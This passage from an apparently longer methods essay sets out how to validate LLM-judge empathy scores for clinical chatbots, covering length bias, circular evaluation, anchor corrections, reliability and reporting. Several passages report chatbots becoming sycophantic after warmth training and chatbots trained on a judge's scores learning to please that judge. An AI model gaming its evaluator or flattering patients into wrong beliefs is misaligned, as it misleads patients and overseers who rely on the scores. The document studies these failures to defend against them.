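Longer replies may score higher because they are better or because the judge rewards length itself. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these explanations by padding some answers with words that add no content and shortening others so that they lose content. Three judges rewarded length itself, preferring the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. Nearly all the judges could also recognise content, as they reliably preferred complete answers to shortened ones. Ansari and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which long medical answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

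A plain correlation between length and score would have been misleading in Lin's data. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet 5 wrote answers more than twice as long as Luna's and scored no better overall. Longer answers to a question tended to cover more of what the official answer required, and the judges gave credit for that. Empathy has no official answer, so padding could matter more. The clinic can add two paragraphs of general remarks about breast health to the reply about the lump and see whether the score for concern rises.

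The wording of the rubric also affects verdicts. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the ranking of judges by severity stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric without the reply, and its predictions were better than chance. This may not be entirely due to bias, since few replies meet a demanding criterion, which makes "fail" a good guess.

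In a second test, whose result is harder to dismiss, the researchers gave a judge two replies to the same patient, one written to meet a criterion and one written to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, compared with 25 percent expected from coin tosses. When the researchers kept the reply and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in only 16.8 percent of cases for one model's replies and 32.2 percent for another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, and better judges probably do better. Another small model wrote the reversed texts, so some pairs may not have been true opposites.

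The test is still worth copying for empathy, because Gemini did worst at detecting dismissive replies in the study by Kumar and colleagues. The clinic could replace "Waiting for Thursday on so little sleep must be exhausting" with "Plenty of people lose sleep over nothing". A judge that gives both versions the same score for concern is not accurate enough to use.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the judge's idea of empathy comes from the same source as the reply it scores. Bowden, Moreno and colleagues (2026) show how hard this can be to detect in *Evaluating the Presence of Empathic Communication in ChatGPT-Produced Clinical Notes*. They had ChatGPT write two clinical notes for each of 20 invented child patients, one neutral in tone and one empathetic. The neutral notes had an average CARE score of 2.6 out of 5, and the empathetic notes averaged 3.8.

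Bowden and colleagues describe the study as "fully AI-based", with no human participants and all data generated in ChatGPT. They also write that "two independent blinded raters" scored the notes. They don't say whether these raters were people or models, and they report no statistic for agreement between them.

If ChatGPT did the scoring, the result shows little more than consistency, because the model wrote what it treats as empathetic language and then scored it as empathetic. If people did the scoring, the result shows that ChatGPT follows an instruction to sound empathetic, which is useful to know but is little evidence about patients. Either way, raters can't tell from a clinical note whether a doctor let the patient tell their story, which is one of the CARE items they scored.

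Even when the chatbot and the judge are different models, the problem remains if the developer gives both the same guidance. If the chatbot's instructions and the judge's rubric both recommend naming the patient's emotion, the chatbot will score well for doing so even if patients find it mechanical. The same happens when developers train a chatbot to raise a judge's scores, because it can learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. People who haven't seen the guidance should therefore score a sample before and after each change. If only the judge's scores rise, the chatbot has become better at producing responses that the judge scores highly.

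*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compared five prompts for an empathy judge and chose the one that agreed best with human ratings. It then used that prompt with both GPT-4o and Gemini.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Sunkavalli tested an anchor set, a fixed group of essays with trusted human scores. Subtracting each judge's average error on the anchors reduced its typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so the first ten gave most of the benefit. Adjusting for how widely each judge spread its scores brought the error to 154, but no method brought it near zero, because the judges also disagreed with people about particular essays.

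The effect on pass/fail verdicts was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56 percent of all essays despite human scores high enough to pass. After correction with 100 anchors, this fell to 10 percent, but the judge now passed another 16 percent that should have failed. With about a quarter of its verdicts wrong, the judge is too inaccurate for a clinic to use to block cold replies automatically, though it could still pick out replies for a nurse to read.

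Pinning means asking the provider for a fixed, dated version of the judge. This prevents unannounced changes, but the pinned version won't be available forever. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study. The clinic therefore also needs a way to detect changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, while the smallest shift required about 100 essays. Correcting each version's scores with its own 100 anchors then removed almost all of the false 133-point drop.

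To reduce halo, Sunkavalli had six cheap judges score each quality in a separate call. The typical correlation between residuals fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Lower correlations don't prove the separate scores are more accurate, so the clinic should also compare each one with its raters' scores. The extra cost is modest. In Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, calling the judges once per criterion cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as giving them the whole rubric at once.

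Judges from other model families can avoid self-preference, and averaging several judges' scores evens out differences in severity, but the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. On all seven datasets with graded scales, four of which were dialogue, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For whole dialogues, the average weighted kappa was 0.61 between judges and 0.35 between judges and human labels. Noisy labels explain some of this gap, since agreement among the human raters was only 0.29.

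Noise is a less convincing explanation for the errors themselves. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. Combining the judges' verdicts was never significantly better than using the best single judge. *MindEval* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mental health conversations, where Claude, GPT and Gemini generally correlated more with one another than with human raters. Judges from three companies may all give the reply about the lump a 5 and miss that it ignores her mother, so people have to provide the anchor scores.

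## Designing a validation study for AI empathy scores

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two chatbots, and the team comparing them hopes to report that system A conveys more empathy to patients than system B. A higher average score for A would not be enough to support that claim. Before collecting any scores, the team should use Kane's four inferences to write down each step that leads from a rater's mark on a transcript to what a patient experiences.

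| Link | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | A high mark reflects what the chatbot's words convey, not their length or polish | Trained raters agree on each item, and scores fall when a dismissive sentence replaces a sympathetic one |
| Generalization | Other raters, other scenarios and another run of the same chatbots would also favour A | Every rater scores both systems on many scenarios, and a decision study shows the averages are reliable |
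| Extrapolation | Patients who chat with A feel better understood than patients who chat with B | Real patients, assigned at random to A or B, rate their own conversations |
| Decision | Patients are better off if the clinic adopts A | A is no less accurate or safe than B |

The claim about patients depends on the first three rows, and the choice of chatbot depends on all four. The team should decide in advance what it will write if the evidence doesn't support one of the links. For example, if observers prefer A but patients rate both systems alike, the team can report that trained observers found A more empathic, but not that patients did.

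### Instruments and scenarios

Patients will chat with the systems in writing over several turns. Observers can rate the transcripts with the ESHCC, the ten-item scale for conversations with machines. The team should average the nine empathy items and report the tenth, fallacy avoidance, separately, because claiming to have lain awake worrying is a different fault from sounding cold. Patients can fill in the CARE questionnaire, reworded for a chatbot.

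Nobody has validated either instrument for this use, so the team needs a pilot. The team can count the "not applicable" answers to each item, as Sweeney and colleagues did for telephone consultations, and settle the wording before the main study. Dropping an item after seeing the results could bias the comparison towards either system. The team could also add the Patient Enablement Instrument, which Sweeney and colleagues used to measure how able patients felt to cope, so that the study measures more than how much patients liked the chatbot.

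The team has to test both systems on the same scenarios, since scores from different scenarios may not be comparable, as Piumatti and colleagues found with OSCE stations. To create the scenarios, the team could sort a year of the clinic's messages by topic and level of distress, draw some at random from each group, and change any identifying details.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots stay both truthful and supportive when a simulated user presses them to agree. Its 500 scenarios are a good model for this kind of sampling because they systematically cover ten rules, six areas of life and three levels of severity. But the researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the one it failed. This selection probably inflated that model's failure rate when they compared it with seven other models. To avoid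 this bias, neither A nor B should help write or choose the validation study's scenarios.

### Conversations, length and blinding

A patient may mention what really frightens her only in her third message, so the team needs full conversations. In the FIGS conversations, which had five replies each, the judge cited failures for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and 94 percent of these came after the first reply. Sycophancy differs from a lack of empathy, but a study of single replies could miss gradual changes in either.

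An actor can play the patient from a brief that lists the facts, the fear and the hints to drop, as simulated patients do in an OSCE. A language model could play the patient more cheaply, but Pulipaka and colleagues found that stronger models in the user's role exposed more failures to respond properly to the user's feelings. The team should therefore use the same model as the patient for both systems and have actors repeat some of the scenarios. Chance also affects the results, as running the same scenarios again changed the rate of these failures by 4 to 11 percentage points.

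If A writes longer replies, the team has to find out whether length explains its scores. Limiting both systems to 100 words would make the comparison fairer, but it would also test versions the clinic doesn't plan to use. The team can run every scenario with both systems as they normally operate, then repeat 20 of them with the word limit. If A's lead disappears under the limit, the team should claim only that A conveys more empathy in the longer replies it normally writes.

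Observers shouldn't know which system they are rating. The team removes product names, formats both sets of transcripts the same way, and asks the observers at the end to guess which system produced each transcript. Patients should know they are talking to a chatbot, but they don't need to know which one. Everyone should receive the same description of it, because a label alone can change an empathy score.

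### Observers and patients

Three trained observers first score practice transcripts until they agree well. Each then scores every transcript from both systems, in a different random order. In this crossed design, a strict observer lowers A's and B's averages equally. The observers score one item across a batch of transcripts before moving to the next item, to limit halo effects. Halfway through, they rescore a few practice transcripts to check for drift.

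The team assigns real patients at random to A or B. They rate the chat as soon as it ends, before they speak to a clinician whose kindness might affect the score. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed per system for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference:

patients per system = 16 × variance ÷ (difference)²

In the Nagoya study of CARE, patients' ratings of the same doctor had a variance of about 66. If the team considers 3 points on the 10 to 50 scale the smallest difference worth acting on, it needs 16 × 66 ÷ 9, or about 117 patients for each system. Ratings of a chatbot may vary more or less, so the team should recalculate the number after the pilot. It should also try to include frightened patients, with a clinician on hand, because it would learn little from a sample of calm people about those who most need empathy.

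### How many scenarios and how many raters

The pilot also shows where the variance in the observers' scores comes from. The team should include several chatbots in it, because two are too few to estimate how much chatbots differ. Suppose it finds these variances on the seven-point scale (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | 0.04 | Some chatbots score higher overall |
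| System by scenario | 0.20 | A does better with the lump, B with a lost prescription |
| System by rater | 0.01 | Ana likes A's style more than Ben does |
| Residual | 0.30 | Everything else |

Raters' overall severity and the difficulty of the scenarios aren't in the table because, in a crossed design, they affect both systems equally. Generalizability theory then gives the reliability of a system's average:

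reliability = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.20/scenarios + 0.01/raters + 0.30/(scenarios × raters))

With ten scenarios and three raters, this is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.0033 + 0.01), or 0.55. The last column of the next table gives the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between A's and B's averages.

| Scenarios | Raters | Ratings per system | Reliability | Margin of error for A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
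| 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.55 | ±0.51 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.63 | ±0.43 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.69 | ±0.38 |
| 33 | 3 | 99 | 0.76 | ±0.31 |
| 60 | 3 | 180 | 0.83 | ±0.25 |

Adding scenarios improves reliability the most. Adding seven raters to the smallest design raises reliability only to 0.63, and even an unlimited number of raters couldn't raise it above 0.67, because they would all be judging the same ten conversations per system. Spreading about the same number of ratings (100) over 33 scenarios gives 0.76.

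For a claim about two particular systems, the margin of error is more useful than the reliability. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance. The error variance is everything in the reliability formula's denominator except the first 0.04. With 60 scenarios and three raters, the error variance is 0.0083 and the margin is 0.25 points. The observers' scores therefore support the claim if A leads by 0.4, but a lead of 0.1 could be due to chance even with this design. The check on length uses 20 scenarios and has a margin of 0.38, so it could detect a large effect of length but would probably miss a small one.

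### When to let an LLM judge score

Once the clinic adopts a system, an LLM judge could score the system's chats one item at a time, using only items on which it has matched trained raters. The judge must match them on transcripts that were not used to tune it, and in exactly the same configuration the clinic will use.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) define a judge as the combination of the model, the prompt template, the rubric, the generation settings, the program that reads the verdict and the software that runs the model. They treat a change to any of these as a new judge.

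To test the judge, trained raters score an anchor set of perhaps 200 transcripts, including poor ones and some from systems other than A and B. The team uses half to improve the prompt and correct the judge's severity, and keeps the other half for the final test, because agreement on the first half can overstate how well the judge matches the raters on new transcripts. In FIGS, the judge's weighted kappa with human labels for sycophancy fell from 0.75 on the validation set to 0.63 on a held-out test set, while for responding to feelings it fell only from 0.70 to 0.66. The judge still did well, since agreement between people was about 0.6 on both measures.

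For each item, the team sets aside one rater at a time and compares how well that rater and the AI judge each agree with the remaining raters. The judge passes if it agrees with them about as well as the rater does, within a margin set in advance. If the raters barely agree with one another, the item fails regardless of how the judge scores it. Under this rule, the version of Gemini that Kumar and colleagues tested would probably pass the item on encouraging people to say more and fail the one on noticing dismissive replies.

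A good overall result can hide this kind of failure. Usami and colleagues tested judges on 485 pairs of answers. One judge met their overall standard with both a neutral rubric and a strict one, but with the strict rubric it chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested whether answers followed precise instructions.

Unlike in routine scoring, the team should check the judge's severity by calculating its average error for A and B separately. If the judge scores both systems half a point too low, the difference between them doesn't change. But if it is harsher on B than on A, perhaps because A comes from the company that made the judge, this biases the comparison. The team can also exclude judges made by either system's developer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) followed this rule, so only GPT and Claude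 models rated Google's models.

Researchers disagree about whether an LLM judge should pass a consistency test before its scores are compared with those of human raters. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends testing consistency first, and requires stable scores across rewordings of the prompt and a reliability above 0.7. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues against treating reliability as a measure of the judge's ability, because it also depends on how much the scored texts differ. A good judge could fall below 0.7 on a set of uniformly polite chats. Rewording the prompt is still an easy way to find an erratic judge, but the clinic should decide whether to use a judge by comparing its scores with those of trained raters.

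If the judge chooses between two replies, the team can show it the same reply twice. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical texts "dark current". Two of their judges showed none in 102 pairs with either a neutral or a strict rubric. The same judges picked the better of two different answers 82 and 87 percent of the time with the neutral rubric, but only 59 and 79 percent with the strict one. A judge can show no preference between identical replies and still miss real differences, so the team needs to test it on both kinds of pairs.

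A judge that passes can score many more conversations, but scoring more of them doesn't remove a bias towards one system. Suppose the judge has the same variances as a human rater in the pilot. One judge scoring 600 scenarios would have a reliability of 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.0003 + 0.01 + 0.0005), or 0.79, which is lower than the 0.83 from three people scoring 60. Nearly all the remaining error would come from the judge favouring some systems over others.

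The team should report the AI judge's scores for each item and not call their total "empathy". If only the items about questions and reassurance pass validation, the total leaves out understanding, and a chatbot could raise it by asking more questions. People should keep scoring the items that fail, on a random sample of chats.

Each new version of the judge has to pass the item-by-item test again. A new severity correction isn't enough, because agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five updates that Sunkavalli examined. To catch unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had each judge score the same 12 essays at the beginning, partway through and at the end of data collection. The clinic could have its judge score the same 12 old transcripts every week.

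### When the score becomes a target

Once a clinic uses an empathy score to choose a chatbot, developers have a reason to train for it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what such training might do. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content, trained five models on the rewritten replies, and then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers.

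| Test condition | Extra wrong answers from warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Average of four question sets | 7.4 |
| The user also states a false belief | 11.0 |
| The user also sounds sad | 11.9 |

The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases for the four question sets were between 4.9 and 8.6 points, so the larger figures presumably come from particular models and conditions. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A clinic that relied on those tests would have missed the problem, which matters because sad patients with mistaken beliefs might write to it.

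Training can make a model less accurate, whatever the style of the replies it is trained on. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. Those models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors in the warm models.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputes this. It reports training three small models on about 16,000 conversations, with either the original replies or warm ones. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. On the four benchmarks that both studies drew on, the warm models scored lower than those trained on the original replies in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

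Both results could be right. The three models in the second study had about 8 billion parameters, while the ones that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold were all much larger. The only model in their study that lost general knowledge was the smallest. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any additional training, while larger ones may lose it mainly after training for warmth. The second study would also have had difficulty detecting an increase in sycophancy, because one of its models sided with the user in 96 percent of cases before any training.

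Another experiment in the second study suggests that training for warmth can reduce honesty. The researchers trained models on answers to the same questions, written either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to the subject. The uniformly warm models scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure in all three comparisons (0.27 against 0.42, 0.22 against 0.51, and 0.55 against 0.62). In a single run with one model, rewarding empathy directly raised empathy but reduced honesty and factual recall.

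Reducing sycophancy can also make a chatbot respond worse to users' feelings. When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64 to 7 percent of conversations, but its failures to respond properly to users' feelings rose from 5.5 to 42 percent. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut sycophancy failures to 25 percent without increasing the other failures. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own rubric, so it may work less well elsewhere.

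Researchers should measure accuracy and safety in the same conversations as empathy. In one scenario, a woman awaiting a scan for a lump could write that it must be harmless because it doesn't hurt, and that she might cancel the scan. A flattering reply would tell her to trust her instincts, while a good one would acknowledge how much she dreads the scan and say that a painless lump still needs one. Clinicians who haven't seen the empathy scores should check each conversation for errors, so that a warm tone doesn't raise both scores.

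The team decides before the study how far A's accuracy can fall below B's before A's lead in empathy no longer matters. Sixty scenarios are too few to rule out rare but serious errors. If A makes no serious errors in 60 conversations, its true rate of such errors could still be about 5 percent, so the safety test needs many more conversations than the empathy test. Clinicians could review the safety test conversations without scoring them for empathy.

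Keeping the test separate from training also helps. Pulipaka and colleagues warn against training models on their judge's scores. The clinic should withhold its scenarios and judge prompt from the developers and replace any scenario that becomes known.

### A smaller study for low-stakes use

The full study requires 360 observer ratings before the length check. At ten minutes per transcript, trained raters would need 60 hours, and the study also needs actors, an accuracy review and about 234 patients. A small clinic could fairly object that it doesn't have the resources to do all this to choose a chatbot. If the standard is too demanding, people may go back to using a single question and an untested LLM judge.

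The study should be as thorough as the consequences of a wrong answer require. If the chatbot will only reschedule appointments and explain where to park, choosing the slightly colder of two systems does little harm. In that case, two trained raters could score both systems on 30 scenarios. That makes 120 ratings, which would take ten hours at five minutes each. With the variances above, this gives a reliability of 0.71 and a margin of error of 0.36 points.

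This version should keep the easy precautions. Both systems get the same scenarios, the raters don't know which system wrote each answer, the report includes word counts, and someone other than the raters checks the answers for errors. Because this version leaves out patients and the LLM judge, it supports only a narrower claim, such as that two trained raters found A more empathic than B in 30 routine conversations. If the difference is within the margin of error, the clinic can choose on price.

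This isn't enough for a chatbot that receives messages about breast lumps. A clinic that can't afford the full study could share scenarios and anchor scores with other clinics, or ask the developer to pay, since it sells to many clinics. If neither is possible, the clinic can still use a chatbot that has passed its accuracy and safety tests, without claiming that patients find it more empathic.

### What to report

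Existing guidelines cover much of what readers need to know about a validation study. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) cover who rated what, whether the raters worked independently, and how certain the agreement figures are. COSMIN, a set of standards for health measurement instruments, also covers content validity and measurement error.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for LLM judges, ranging from the context of the evaluation to the harm that wrong results could cause. One is whether the concept should be measured at all. Empathy may not be worth measuring in a parking assistant, for example. Another is when the researchers stopped adjusting the judge, since readers should know if they tried 40 prompts and reported the best.

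The protocol by Usami and colleagues, which Sunkavalli describes as a datasheet for judges, ties each reported property to a test the judge could fail and to the consequences of an error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends also recording how often the software couldn't read the judge's answer and what it did instead. A program that silently enters a 3 for every unreadable answer would make two chatbots look more alike than they are.

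The checklist below combines this guidance with the checks specific to empathy.

| Topic | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The exact claim, the decision it will inform, the smallest difference that matters, and any changes to the plan |
| Systems | Model versions, instructions, dates and length limits |
| Instrument | Wording, changes from the original, evidence for this medium and kind of rater, and "not applicable" answers by item |
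| Scenarios | Where they came from, how the team chose them, who played the patient, and how many times each ran |
| Observers | Number, background, training, whether they worked independently, and how well they could guess the system |
| Patients | Recruitment, random assignment, what they knew about the chatbot, and how many dropped out |
| Agreement | The exact statistic for each item, for one rater and for the average, with confidence intervals |
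| Precision | Variance from each source, reliability, and the margin of error for the difference between systems |
| Halo and length | Results for altered replies, and scores with and without a word limit |
| LLM judge | Every part of its configuration, the full prompt, how many prompts the team tried, and why it stopped |
| Judge against people | Agreement by item on held-out transcripts, average error for each system, preferences between identical replies, unreadable answers, and results after each version change |
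| Accuracy and safety | Errors in the same conversations, who checked for them, and the highest error rate the data can't rule out |
| Consequences | Who could be harmed if the conclusion is wrong, and whether developers trained on the score |
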